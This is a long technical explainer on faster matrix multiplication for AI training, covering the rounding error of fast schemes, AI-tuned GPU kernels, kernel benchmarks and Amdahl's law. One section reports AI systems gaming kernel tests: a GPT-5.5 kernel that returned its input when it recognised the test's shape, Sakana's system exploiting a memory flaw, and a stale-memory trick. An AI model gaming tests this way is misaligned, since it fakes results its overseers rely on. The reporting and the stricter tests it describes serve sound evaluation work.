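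Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits, and take a11 = 1, a12 = 0.01, b12 = 1 and b22 = 100. The correct value of c12 is 1 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 2, and the standard method gets it right. Strassen's scheme calculates c12 as p3 + p5:

- p3 = a11(b12 − b22) = 1 × (1 − 100) = −99
- p5 = (a11 + a12)b22 = 1.01 × 100, but the computer rounds 1.01 to 1.0 and gets 100

The result is 1, half the correct value. Both products contain the large b22, so a small error in the factor that multiplies it causes a large error in the result.

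The guarantees for the two methods differ in the same way. Let u be the largest relative error of a single rounding. For the standard method, the error of an entry c_ij is at most about

K × u × (|a_i1·b_1j| + … + |a_iK·b_Kj|)

This depends only on row i of A and column j of B. Large numbers elsewhere in the matrices make no difference. For Strassen's scheme and its relatives, the guarantee has the weaker form

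f × u × (largest entry of A) × (largest entry of B)

so a single very large entry can ruin small results that have nothing to do with it. For large matrices, each level of Strassen's scheme makes the factor f about three times what it would be for the standard method, and two levels make it nine times as large.

AlphaTensor's schemes vary widely on this measure, although they all use 49 multiplications, as do two levels of Strassen's scheme. Brown quotes figures from the paper's supplement of 144 for two levels of Strassen's scheme and 136 to 1,046 for AlphaTensor's 4×4 schemes. The safest of these has a slightly smaller error bound than Strassen's, and the riskiest has one about seven times as large as Strassen's.

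Those are worst cases. To estimate the typical error, Xie and colleagues treat the roundings as random and independent. In their model, each product adds an amount of squared error proportional to |u|² × |v|² × |w|², where u, v and w are the lists that define the product and |u|² is the sum of the squares of u's entries. Adding this up over all products gives a number Φ for the scheme, and

(relative error)² ≈ 2s² × Φ ÷ mkn

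where s is the typical relative rounding error of the number format.

The standard method for a 2×2 grid has eight products, and each of their lists contains a single 1, so Φ = 8. In Strassen's scheme, p1 has two non-zero entries in every list and contributes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Each of the other six products has two non-zero entries in two of its lists and one in the third, so it contributes 4. The total is 32, four times the standard method's, so the typical error is twice as large. Φ multiplies across levels of recursion, so the error is four times the standard method's after two levels and eight times after three.

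### More accurate versions of the same scheme

The identity that removed the complex numbers from AlphaEvolve's scheme can also reduce rounding error, because changing the coefficients changes Φ. Dumas and colleagues had changed the coefficients of Strassen's scheme to find a version that they thought was probably the most accurate by a worst-case measure. Xie and colleagues proved that it is, and that it also has the lowest possible Φ, 200/9 or about 22.2. Its typical error is 5/3 times the standard method's, compared with twice for Strassen's original scheme.

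Every exact seven-multiplication scheme for 2×2 matrices of real numbers is a transformed version of Strassen's, so under this model none can have less than 5/3 times the standard method's error. Applying the best version recursively gives 2.8 times the standard method's error after two levels and 4.6 times after three.

Measurements support the model fairly well. Xie and colleagues ran 2,352 products from the layers of five language models through a real 8-bit kernel. The version with the lowest Φ was more accurate than Strassen's original in 98.4% of cases, and it typically reduced error by 15%, close to the predicted 17%. Its running time on an H100 was within 1% of the original's, so anyone already planning to use Strassen's scheme can get the extra accuracy with almost no loss of speed.

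How a fast scheme is programmed also affects its accuracy. AlphaTensor's implementation usually rounds the block products to a shorter format before writing them to memory, whereas FalconGEMM adds them up on the chip at higher precision. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered the relative error by about 17.2% compared with AlphaTensor's implementation. The figure does not show how FalconGEMM's error compares with that of the standard method.

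### What 8-bit and 4-bit formats add

Rounding changes a number by at most 0.4% in bfloat16, but by up to 6% in the usual 8-bit format for AI, which has only four significant bits. Doubling or quadrupling the bfloat16 error may be harmless, but the 8-bit format leaves much less room for extra error.

Xie and colleagues simulated 20 of AlphaTensor's schemes in 8-bit arithmetic, with one level of recursion and random inputs. The table shows five. "Best basis" is the lowest-Φ version of each scheme that a numerical search found.

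| Grid | Multiplications | Saving | Relative error | Error compared with standard | Same, best basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | – | – | 3.6% | 1.0 | – |
| ⟨2,2,2⟩ | 7 | 12.5% | 8.7% | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| ⟨3,4,5⟩ | 47 | 21.7% | 13.0% | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| ⟨5,5,5⟩ | 98 | 21.6% | 13.8% | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| ⟨4,5,5⟩ | 76 | 24.0% | 13.9% | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| ⟨4,4,4⟩ | 49 | 23.4% | 25.1% | 7.0 | 3.5 |

The schemes that save the most multiplications tend to be the least accurate. AlphaTensor's 4×4 scheme, which uses as many multiplications as two levels of Strassen's, raises a 3.6% error to 25%. Even its best version is less accurate than two levels of the best 2×2 scheme should be, according to the formula.

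Four-bit formats would make this even harder. The common 4-bit floating-point format can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, all multiplied by a scale that a group of numbers shares. A fast scheme has to add entries before multiplying them, and most such sums aren't among these values. With an unchanged scale, 3 + 1.5 becomes 4, an 11% error before any multiplication. A kernel could keep the sums in a longer format, but it would have to multiply at that format's slower rate. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues tested anything shorter than eight bits.

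### Tests on finished language models

An error in a matrix product matters only if it makes the model worse. Xie and colleagues measured this effect in Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, by replacing the products in every linear layer except the output layer. They tested the model on multiple-choice questions from two science tests, OpenBookQA and ARC-Easy.

| Multiplication method | OpenBookQA correct | ARC-Easy correct | ARC-Easy answers that depend on later text |
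|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 16-bit | 34.6% | 84.2% | 0% |
| Standard, 8-bit | 33.8% | 83.3% | 0% |
| FalconGEMM, 8-bit, separate | 31.7% | 80.0% | 10.8% |
| FalconGEMM, 8-bit, fused | 32.9% | 78.3% | 14.2% |
| Two levels of Strassen, 8-bit | 18.8% | 39.6% | 60.0% |
| One level, repaired | 35.4% | 82.5% | 6.7% |
| Two levels, repaired | 32.9% | 80.8% | 12.1% |

With two levels of plain Strassen in 8-bit arithmetic, the model's OpenBookQA score fell below the 25% expected from guessing. With FalconGEMM, which used one level of Strassen's scheme here, the model lost two to six percentage points. Each test had only 240 questions, so a difference of two or three points could be chance.

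The repaired versions first rescale each token's row of numbers so that a row of large values doesn't swamp the row added to it. They also jointly round the weight sums to reduce the error in the output. These repairs recovered almost all of the lost accuracy.

The harm is also hard to predict from the scheme alone. Two-level Strassen has 512 versions that differ only in the signs of their coefficients. Φ depends only on the coefficients' sizes, so it is the same for all 512, as are the other standard error measures that Xie and colleagues examined. But on Qwen2.5-14B, these versions raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by factors of 1.4 to 1,056. Strassen's original signs gave a factor of 63.

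The main cause was the first token of each passage, which had extremely large values in this model. Strassen's scheme adds that token's row to other rows, and the resulting errors spread, much as happened with b22 in the two-digit example. Rescaling the rows beforehand reduced the gap between the best and worst versions to 8%.

Perplexity rose less on most other models. For Yi-6B, it rose by factors of only 1.12 to 1.25. Even so, every version raised perplexity by at least 4% on all seven models, while the standard 8-bit kernel never raised it by more than 1.4%.

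Xie and colleagues tested Strassen's scheme, without recursion, on two larger models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B. In 8-bit arithmetic, the original version of the scheme raised the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) by 0.108 on Qwen and 0.135 on Llama compared with the unquantized models. The most accurate version reduced these increases to 0.049 and 0.122, though the evidence for the improvement on Llama was borderline.

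### Tokens that leak into one another

The last column of the table shows a less obvious problem with Strassen's scheme, which makes a language model's output for an early token depend slightly on later text. In the model's linear layers, each row of the input belongs to one token. Strassen's scheme splits the rows into an upper and a lower half and adds one to the other, so in a passage of 8,192 tokens it adds the row for token 4,097 to the row for token 1. In exact arithmetic, the later token's contribution cancels, but rounding leaves a trace of it.

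To test whether later text affected the model's earlier outputs, Xie and colleagues replaced only the text after the position they were scoring. The outputs didn't change with standard kernels, but with FalconGEMM the model changed its answer to 11–14% of the ARC-Easy questions. Repairing accuracy didn't fix the problem. Text in one user's request can also affect the output for another user's request in the same batch. The researchers used the model's five most likely next words for one request to identify which of 32 texts the other request contained, and they were right at least 99% of the time.

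They also proved that a scheme without this mixing, in which no block product carries a later group of tokens into an earlier group's output, needs all mkn multiplications. Their solution is to use whole numbers, which add without rounding, so the unwanted terms cancel exactly. The sums must still fit into eight bits, which limits the inputs to between −63 and 63 for one level of Strassen's scheme and between −31 and 31 for two, instead of −127 to 127. One level therefore loses about one bit of precision. The integer kernels with the 1.2–5.6% serving gain work this way. A method that adjusts the rounding of a finished model's weights partly makes up for the lost bit, but it would be difficult to repeat after every training update.

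Leakage could be more harmful in training than in use, because a language model learns by predicting the next token, and the leaked text includes that token. Xie and colleagues found no sign that leaked text shifted the model's predictions toward that text, but they tested finished models, which had no chance to learn to exploit the leak. A model trained with such a kernel might learn to do so, and would then do worse when generating text, because no later tokens exist to leak.

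### Whether training would tolerate the error

Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues trained a model with a fast scheme, so it is still unknown how much of this error a training run can tolerate. Developers already train in 8-bit formats, so training can tolerate a fair amount of rounding error, and a model trained with a slightly inaccurate kernel can adapt to it, while a finished model can't. But the backward pass multiplies derivatives, whose sizes often vary greatly from one token to the next, and Strassen's scheme is least accurate on such inputs.

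In 16-bit training the error is much less likely to be a problem. Rounding to bfloat16 is 16 times finer than rounding to the 8-bit format, so even after Strassen's scheme doubles the error, the result should be about eight times as accurate as a standard 8-bit product. But a developer who can accept more error would gain more speed by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which doubles an H100's peak rate for matrix products. One level of Strassen's scheme can raise the speed by at most 14%, and usually lowers it on that chip.

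## AI-written kernels that keep the multiplication count unchanged

AI systems have also made matrix multiplication faster without changing the arithmetic. They write or adjust kernels for the standard method. These kernels still perform 2MNK operations, but they spend less time waiting for data and leave fewer processors idle. The possible gain depends on how well the existing kernel uses the chip. A kernel that runs at 80% of the peak rate can become at most 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as fast, and one that runs at 90% at most 1.11 times. Google has trained its Gemini models with a kernel that AI tuned this way.

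### What a kernel's author can change

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L2*, describe how a typical kernel multiplies matrices on an Nvidia GPU:

1. The kernel divides C into tiles of BM × BN entries and gives each tile to one of the chip's processors.
2. The processor loads a BM × BK piece of A and a BK × BN piece of B from main memory into its own small, fast memory.
3. The Tensor Cores multiply the two pieces and add the result to a running sum for the tile.
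4. The processor repeats steps 2 and 3 along the whole K dimension, then writes the finished tile to main memory.

For one tile, the processor loads (BM + BN) × K numbers and performs 2 × BM × BN × K operations. A 128 × 128 tile gives 128 operations per number loaded, and a 256 × 256 tile gives 256. Larger tiles therefore require loading less data per operation, but they take up more of the processor's memory, and having fewer tiles makes it harder to keep all the processors busy.

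Su and colleagues' AI system found an unusual tile size for multiplying an 8,192 × 2,048 matrix by a 2,048 × 512 matrix on an A100. Programmers usually pick a tile height that divides the number of rows. The system chose 160, which doesn't divide 8,192, and added 128 rows of zeros to make it fit. This creates 1.6% more work, but the kernel was 15% faster than Nvidia's. Counting the rounds that the A100's 108 processors need suggests why:

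| Tile height | Speed compared with Nvidia's library | Tiles | Rounds | Share of processor slots filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | +0.4% | 256 | 3 | 79% |
| 160 | +15.2% | 208 | 2 | 96% |
| 256 | −15.7% | 128 | 2 | 59% |

The last three columns are calculated for tiles 128 columns wide, with each processor working on one tile at a time. Each round takes 25% longer with a tile height of 160 than with 128, but the work needs only two rounds instead of three. It should therefore take 17% less time, and the measured difference was 13%.

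The order in which the tiles are computed also affects speed. If 64 processors work on a single row of tiles, they need one strip of A and 64 strips of B. If they work on an 8 × 8 square of tiles, they need only eight strips of each, which are more likely to fit into the shared cache. Su and colleagues' system reordered the tiles in 99% of the largest products but in only 44% of the small ones, where most of the data fits into the cache anyway.

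A good kernel also loads the next pieces of A and B while the Tensor Cores are multiplying the current ones. Two or three buffers were enough for this when K was at most 128, but the fastest kernels for K above 8,192 used six or more. Buffers and tiles share the same limited memory, so a programmer can't choose the best number of buffers and the best tile size separately.

Finally, a kernel can fuse the matrix product with the operation that follows it. In the forward pass of the 32-billion-parameter K2 model, the feed-forward product produces 218 million numbers for a sequence of 8,192 tokens. A separate kernel that applied a function to each number would have to read and write a total of 872 million bytes. That takes about 0.3 milliseconds on a TPU v5p, compared with 4.9 milliseconds for the product. A fused kernel applies the function to each tile before writing it to memory, which saves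 about 6% of the combined time. In training, the saving is smaller if the backward pass also needs the original numbers.

### Why vendor libraries leave room for improvement

Nvidia's engineers know all these techniques, but they can't tune a kernel by hand for every case. The best settings depend on M, N and K, the chip, and the number format of the running sum. According to Su and colleagues, these settings rarely carry over from one chip design to the next. Nvidia's cuBLAS library therefore contains ready-made kernels and uses a quick rule to choose among them.

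That rule often fails to pick the fastest kernel. Su and colleagues' kernels were on average 19.2% faster than cuBLAS, but only 11.4% faster than the best of up to 100 Nvidia kernels timed for each shape. Timing Nvidia's own kernels instead of relying on the rule must therefore give a speedup of about 7%. Su and colleagues also cite an Nvidia team that gained 13% by optimizing one type of matrix product for a single model, DeepSeek-R1.

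### AlphaEvolve in Google's own systems

In 2025, Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, the system behind the 48-multiplication scheme, on a matrix multiplication kernel for training Gemini. Google's engineers had written a rule that picks the tile sizes for any matrix shape. AlphaEvolve evolved a replacement, timing each candidate on real TPUs. The researchers collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, gave AlphaEvolve half of them and kept the other half for testing.

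The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the engineers' rule and reduced Gemini's overall training time by 1%. The overall reduction is much smaller because this kernel accounts for only a small part of the training run. Google put the rule into production. The rule carried little risk of wrong results because it changes only how the kernel divides up the work.

The baseline was Google's earlier rule, not an outside library, so the 23% partly reflects how much that rule could be improved. Novikov and colleagues don't name the Gemini model or the TPU generation. They also don't say whether "23% speedup" means 23% less time or 23% more work per second, which would be 19% less time.

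AlphaEvolve also sped up a FlashAttention kernel. Novikov and colleagues report a 32% speedup for one configuration of one model, while Google DeepMind's announcement gives "up to a 32.5% speedup". The steps before and after the kernel became 15% faster. The kernel is used to run trained models on GPUs, so the result doesn't shorten training. AlphaEvolve edited low-level code that the compiler had already optimized. The researchers compared each edited version with the original on random inputs, and experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

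AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix unit. Google's chip design software later found the same simplification independently, so AlphaEvolve's contribution was to find it earlier.

Google's later publications add little about training. Google Cloud's product description repeats the 23% and 1% figures. In a May 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues report that Google now regularly uses AlphaEvolve in designing TPUs, but give no new figure for Gemini's training time. They also report much larger gains by two customers. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformer models, and Schrödinger, which makes software for drug discovery, trained and ran its models of molecular forces about four times as fast. The update gives no baseline for either result. Klarna's model also improved in quality, so the changes probably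 went beyond kernels.

### CUDA-L2 against Nvidia's libraries

Su and colleagues trained a language model to write kernels for 16-bit matrix multiplication on the A100. They continued its training on code in CUDA, the language used to program Nvidia's GPUs, and then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a kernel, receives a score and learns to write higher-scoring ones. The score was the kernel's speed relative to a reference kernel, minus penalties for numerical error and for long code. They also gave the model detailed measurements of each kernel, such as how often the data it needed was in the cache.

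They tested the results on 1,000 shapes, made from every combination of ten values for M, N and K between 64 and 16,384:

| Baseline | Average gain | Shapes on which CUDA-L2 was faster |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's standard function | 22.0% | 90% |
| cuBLAS, better of two data layouts | 19.2% | 88% |
| cuBLASLt, library's first choice | 16.8% | 91% |
| cuBLASLt, fastest of up to 100 candidates | 11.4% | 79% |

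The last row is the fairest comparison for training. A training run repeats the same few matrix shapes for weeks, so it is quite practical for developers to time a hundred kernels for each shape. Su and colleagues also report a larger gain, 15.9% against the same baseline, when the chip pauses between products, as it might while waiting for users' requests. Developers try to avoid such pauses during training.

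Even 11.4% may not apply to large training runs. Only 64 of the 1,000 shapes have all three dimensions of at least 4,096, so the average mostly describes smaller products. The results also don't cover any successor to the A100, which Nvidia released in 2020.

The accuracy check also doesn't show whether a kernel keeps its running sums in 16 or 32 bits. Su and colleagues filled the matrices with random zeros and ones, so that every correct result is a whole number, and required exact agreement for results below 2,048. This is a good way to catch a kernel that skips part of the work. But the 16-bit format used here can represent every whole number up to 2,048, so a kernel with 16-bit sums would also pass. Above that limit, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, and the check ignores larger results. Su and colleagues consider both kinds of sum valid. A developer would want to know which one a kernel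 uses before training with it, since K is often in the thousands.

### Kernel benchmarks and their baselines

Most other evidence comes from benchmarks that cover many operations besides matrix multiplication. *KernelBench*, published in 2025, consists of 250 tasks in which a language model tries to rewrite code from PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, as a faster kernel. At the time, the best models matched PyTorch's speed in fewer than 20% of cases.

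By 2026 the reported results were much better, but part of the improvement came from a slow baseline. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *KernelBench-Verified* that KernelBench's PyTorch baseline multiplied 32-bit matrices on the GPU's general-purpose cores. A single setting moves this work to the Tensor Cores, which can be up to eight times as fast, with a small loss of precision. Kernels that did little more than call Nvidia's library with that setting on looked like major improvements.

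When the baseline also used the setting and the correctness tests were stricter, kernels from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best of seven models, fell from 1.43 to 0.88 times PyTorch's speed. No model beat PyTorch on average at any of the three difficulty levels. The change was largest for chains of several operations, where the new baseline alone reduced GPT-5.5's result from 1.67 to 0.88.

The same model still reached 1.63 on those chains in bfloat16, for which PyTorch uses the Tensor Cores by default. This setup is closer to how developers train large models. But the gain came from fusing operations, and PyTorch ran each operation as a separate kernel in this test. PyTorch's compiler fuses operations automatically and would have been harder to beat.

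Zhang, Yu and colleagues took the best of five attempts but didn't let the models run and revise their code, so the scores underestimate what AI agents can do. In PyTorch's *KernelAgent*, several agents use hardware measurements to improve a kernel step by step. On the 100 single-operation tasks, its kernels were on average 1.56 times as fast as the output of PyTorch's compiler, and faster on 65 of the tasks. They reached 89% of the roofline limit on an H100, which leaves room for a further gain of about 12%.

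*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), Nvidia's own benchmark, measures kernels against that kind of limit. It contains 235 problems from 124 AI models, including 46 from the backward pass, with a calculation of the shortest time a B200 chip could take on each. A kernel scores 0.5 if it matches a reference version and 1 if it reaches the hardware limit. An AI agent's kernels had a median score of 0.73. Distance from the hardware limit is a better guide than speedup to how much remains to be gained, because it doesn't depend on how slow the reference version is.

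The largest reported speedups appear in the system cards that AI developers publish with new models. Anthropic's June 2026 card reports that Claude Mythos 5 made one kernel 431 times as fast. The company estimates that a 300-fold speedup on this task would take a person 40 hours. If the final kernel did the same work on the same chip, the starting version ran at less than 0.25% of the speed the hardware allows. The result is evidence of skill at optimizing very slow code, and no kernel in a training run has nearly that much room for improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, no longer includes the task. Recent models had passed the highest human baselines on many tasks of this type.

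### How a faulty test produces a false speedup

A speedup is the old kernel's time divided by the new kernel's time. It is meaningful only if both kernels do the same work, and an AI system rewarded for speed will tend to skip any work that the test doesn't check.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues describe a clear case in which GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others alone. KernelBench drew its test inputs from between 0 and 1, so the right answer was always the input itself. The kernel checked whether the input had the shape used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged. It passed, with a reported speedup of 374 times. Trying other shapes wouldn't have revealed the trick, because the kernel calculated ReLU properly for those. The researchers found it by reversing the signs of the inputs.

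Three other KernelBench tasks always produced zero, whatever the input, so a kernel could pass without calculating anything. In the stricter tests, Zhang, Yu and colleagues dropped these tasks and ran every kernel on its original input and on that input multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. Two language models then examined the code of the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch, and a manual review of those both flagged confirmed four more cheats.

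The best-known false claim came from the Japanese company Sakana AI, which announced in February 2025 that its AI CUDA Engineer had produced kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's. Outside users tested them and found that some of the speedups weren't real. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the test program that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

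A kernel can pass a correctness test without doing any arithmetic if the test leaves the correct result in memory. Suppose the test program computes that result first and then frees the memory that holds it. If the new kernel allocates the same amount of memory, it may receive the same block, with the result still inside. It can then return the block unchanged, and its output will match the correct result exactly.

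Attempts to game the evaluation remain common. Lin and colleagues flagged 14.5% of their agent's submissions for this. Their test program now runs each kernel in a separate process, holds the chip's clock speed constant and empties the cache between runs.

Speedup figures can be misleading even when the kernels are legitimate. *CUDA-L1* (2025), on the predecessor of CUDA-L2, reports an average speedup of 3.12-fold on KernelBench, but a few kernels with speedups of up to 120-fold raised that average, and the median was 1.42-fold. Hardware differences can also distort a comparison. Anthropic found that its test of how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model had run on several types of processor. With a single type, Claude Mythos Preview's speedup rose from 42-fold to 61-fold.

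A rough calculation can expose the worst errors, and Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* added a guide for ruling out physically impossible results. For example, multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices by the standard method takes 1.1 trillion operations, which an H100 needs at least 1.1 milliseconds to do at its 16-bit peak. A reported time of 0.5 milliseconds would be too short even for a fast scheme with 25% fewer multiplications, so the kernel must have skipped work, used a shorter number format or received credit for something it didn't do.

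### Tuned kernels compared with fast schemes

The gains from the two approaches are similar in size where both work, but tuning works on more chips.

| Method | Chip and format | Baseline | Change in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's tiling rule (Novikov and colleagues) | TPU, format not given | Google's earlier rule | +23% |
| CUDA-L2 (Su and colleagues) | A100, 16-bit | Nvidia's library, fastest candidate | +11.4% |
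| FalconGEMM, fast schemes | H20, 16-bit | cuBLAS | +7.5% |
| Strassen's scheme | H100, 8-bit | Standard 8-bit kernel | 11–21% slower |

Tuning is also safer for accuracy. A different tile size can change the order in which the chip adds the products, which can change the last digits of the result, but the standard method's error guarantee still holds. Unlike Strassen's scheme, tuning can't cause later text to leak into earlier outputs. The remaining risks are that a kernel keeps the running sum at lower precision or contains an error that the tests miss.

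There is also much stronger evidence that these kernels are used in training. Google trains Gemini with AlphaEvolve's tiling rule and has measured the effect on a whole run, though the only figure is Google's own and is just 1%. Fast schemes have no comparable published case.

Developers can use a tuned kernel inside a fast scheme, because the scheme still needs an ordinary kernel for its block products. But a faster kernel also raises the matrix size at which a fast scheme starts to save time. On an H100, for example, raising the kernels from 70% to 80% of the chip's peak makes every product 14% faster and moves the break-even size for Strassen's scheme from about n = 10,800 to about 12,300.

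## From a faster multiplication to a shorter training run

When Novikov and colleagues made a kernel for training Gemini 23% faster, the training time fell by only 1%. Amdahl's law connects the two figures. Suppose that a share f of a program's running time becomes s times as fast and the rest doesn't change. The new running time, as a fraction of the old one, is

**1 − f + f/s**

The saving is f × (1 − 1/s), so even an infinitely fast kernel can't save more than f.

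For Gemini, f = 0.01 ÷ (1 − 1/1.23), which is about 5%. Any reduction between 0.5% and 1.5% would round to 1%, so f could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. Matrix products take up a far larger share in published profiles of other models, so the tuned kernel probably handles only some of Gemini's products.

Amdahl's law can be quite accurate. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) describes a faster way of generating text during training. Generation took 65–72% of each training step. The method made generation 1.77 times as fast in one experiment and 1.54 times as fast in another, which made the whole step 1.41 and 1.35 times as fast. With f = 0.65 in the first experiment and f = 0.72 in the second, the law gives 1.39 and 1.34.

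### Where the time in a training step goes

*Chopper* (Kurzynski, Aga and Wu, 2025) recorded every kernel while eight AMD MI300X chips trained Llama 3 8B, a dense model. Matrix products took about 60% of the time in the forward and backward passes. Attention and memory-bound operations, such as normalisation, which rescales each token's list of numbers, took much of the rest. The optimizer's share was small. These runs didn't fuse small operations into larger kernels, so a well-tuned run would probably spend a larger share of its time on matrix products. The runs also used a single machine, which avoids the slower network between machines.

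For much larger models, Nvidia's report *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) puts matrix products at about 70% of execution time in the dense Llama-3 405B but under 50% in DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model. Part of the difference comes from sorting tokens by expert and putting them back in order. Dense models don't need this step, which takes about 9% of a layer's time even after optimization.

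Attention takes a larger share of the computation as sequences get longer, because the number of operations it needs grows with the square of their length. In a profile of DeepSeek-V4 training on Huawei's Ascend chips, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) found that one attention kernel, which computes derivatives in the backward pass, took 17% of all kernel time. Multiplying tokens by weights faster would not reduce the time this kernel takes.

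Communication between chips can take more time than anything else. When experts are on different chips, every layer has to send tokens to them and collect the results, which can take up to 60% of DeepSeek-V3's training time without optimization. A faster communication library reduced this to 30–40%, and Nvidia's engineers then got it below 5% on H100s by running the communication at the same time as the computation. But the communication occupied some of each chip's processors, which made the matrix products about 20% less efficient.

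Chips also sit idle. Large models often run as a pipeline, in which each group of chips holds some of the layers and passes small batches to the next group. With four stages and 12 small batches, each stage works for 12 of 15 time slots and is idle for the other three, or 20% of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 15–25% as a rule of thumb for four stages. Faster matrix multiplication shortens this idle time too, because each stage is waiting for other stages to finish their multiplications.

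Other gaps appear when the CPU can't start kernels fast enough. The DeepSeek-V4 profile contains 206,503 kernel launches with an average duration of 0.2 milliseconds. Nvidia made DeepSeek-V3 training 10% faster on its GB200 chips by recording sequences of launches and replaying them. Making matrix products 10% faster would speed up training by less than that, because they take only part of the training time.

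Finally, hardware failures and other interruptions force long runs to restart from a saved copy. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a utilisation of 21% during steady pre-training on Nvidia's B300, but 18% when the average includes the warm-up after restarts. Restarts therefore reduced this run's output by about a seventh.

### Why matrix products dominate the arithmetic but not the time

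Matrix products make up nearly all the operations in training but may take only half of the running time. In the K2 feed-forward example, a separate kernel that applied a function to the results added 0.3 milliseconds of data movement to a 4.9-millisecond product. If the function needs one operation per number, it accounts for 0.01% of the operations but 6% of the time. Communication and waiting also take time, and they add no operations.

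Utilisation gives a rough way to estimate f for runs without a published profile. Let u be the run's utilisation and e the share of the peak rate that the chip reaches while it is computing products. If nearly all counted operations are in products, then

f ≈ u ÷ e

A training run with 40% utilisation whose matrix multiplications reach 60% of the hardware's peak throughput spends about two thirds of its time on them. If utilisation is 20% and the multiplications still reach 60% of peak, the run spends one third of its time on them.

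Reported utilisation varies widely. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38–43% for Llama 3.1 on H100s. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of 21% in pre-training, with a peak of 31%, and 8% in a later phase on 64 chips. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) gives the speed of a training system for mixture-of-experts models with up to 1.2 trillion parameters. The calculated figures in this table are that paper's speeds and Nvidia's, divided by each chip's peak speed.

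| Model | Chip and format | Utilisation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | H100 | 38–43% | Reported |
| Qwen3-235B | H100, 16-bit | 32% | Calculated, benchmark |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GB300, 8-bit | 25% | Calculated, benchmark |
| EngGPT2 | A100, 16-bit | 21% | Reported |
| Beam | B300 | 18–21% | Reported |
| DeepSeek-V3 | H100, 8-bit | 19% | Calculated, benchmark |
| Olmo-core test, 1.2 trillion parameters | B300, 8-bit | 17% | Calculated |

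The 8-bit figures are somewhat too low because these systems still do part of their arithmetic in 16 bits, where peak throughput is half as high. On the other hand, Nvidia's benchmarks gave every expert the same number of tokens, which doesn't happen in a real run.

Utilisation can be low even when products take much of the time, since the products may be slow. Kurzynski and colleagues traced the gap between actual and ideal product times to several causes, including matrix units that weren't fully busy and competition with communication. The largest cause was that the chips ran below their maximum clock speed. A newer version of the software that distributes the model's weights raised the average clock speed by 20–25% at almost the same power. By comparison, one level of Strassen's scheme can make a product at most 14% faster.

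### Split layers and small experts

The share of time to use in Amdahl's law is the share spent on matrix products that a fast scheme can speed up, which is less than the share spent on all matrix products. A fast scheme saves time on a product only if the product's break-even figure, calculated from its dimensions, exceeds the chip's ρ. Splitting a weight matrix across chips lowers that figure, and in the K2 example an eight-way split cut it by more than half.

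Mixture-of-experts models reduce it further. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to eight of its 256 experts, so a sequence of 4,096 tokens gives each expert an average of 128 rows to multiply. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* describes the usual remedy, which is to put different experts on different chips and pool the tokens from all the chips. In Nvidia's GB200 setup, 64 chips hold four experts each, and each expert receives 64 × 128 = 8,192 rows. Pooling the tokens requires the communication described above.

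Pooling helps the standard kernel much more than it helps a fast scheme. The expert matrices of the largest K2 model measure 6,144 × 1,792 or the reverse. For one level of Strassen's scheme, the forward product with a 6,144 × 1,792 matrix has these figures:

| Rows per expert | Break-even figure |
|---|---|
| 128 | 11 |
| 8,192 | 123 |
| Unlimited | 147 |

The H20 has a ρ of 74, so Strassen's scheme would save time there with 8,192 rows. On the TPU v5p (328) and the H100 (591), no number of rows would be enough, because the width of 1,792 is too small. For the reversed matrix and the backward products, the scheme would save time at a somewhat higher ρ in some cases, but never above 250. Tao and colleagues merge two expert matrices that share an input into one wider matrix. For K2's experts, that would raise the maximum to 344, which is enough for the TPU v5p only with an impractically large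 number of rows.

Experts can nevertheless be large enough for the standard method to run efficiently. Tao and colleagues divided one large product into four or eight expert-sized ones with the same total arithmetic. With up to 128 rows, the divided version ran at 58–65% of the original speed, but with 256 to 4,096 rows it reached 94–96%. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) reports that its long sequences and wide layers kept the expert kernel fully busy without pooling. A matrix large enough for the standard method can still be much too small for Strassen's scheme. For square matrices on an H100, the standard product becomes compute-bound at about n = 900, while Strassen's scheme breaks even at about n = 15,400.

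Even the standard method becomes slow when each expert receives very few tokens. *Cross-Platform Fused MoE Dispatch in Triton* (2026) measured 111.5 trillion operations per second on an A100 with 512 tokens and eight experts, but 7.8 trillion with the same tokens and 256 experts.

When Zhu and colleagues tested FalconGEMM on finished models, its use of fast schemes varied with model design. On the H20 in 8-bit arithmetic, it chose a fast scheme for 98% of the linear layers in the video generator HunyuanVideo, but for only 58% in DeepSeek-R1, which has the same design as DeepSeek-V3. Choosing a scheme would be harder in training, because the number of rows per expert changes at every step and the chip itself calculates it. Sending the numbers to the CPU to choose a scheme would stall the chip, and both Nvidia and Tao and colleagues redesigned their software to avoid that delay.

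### Reinforcement learning

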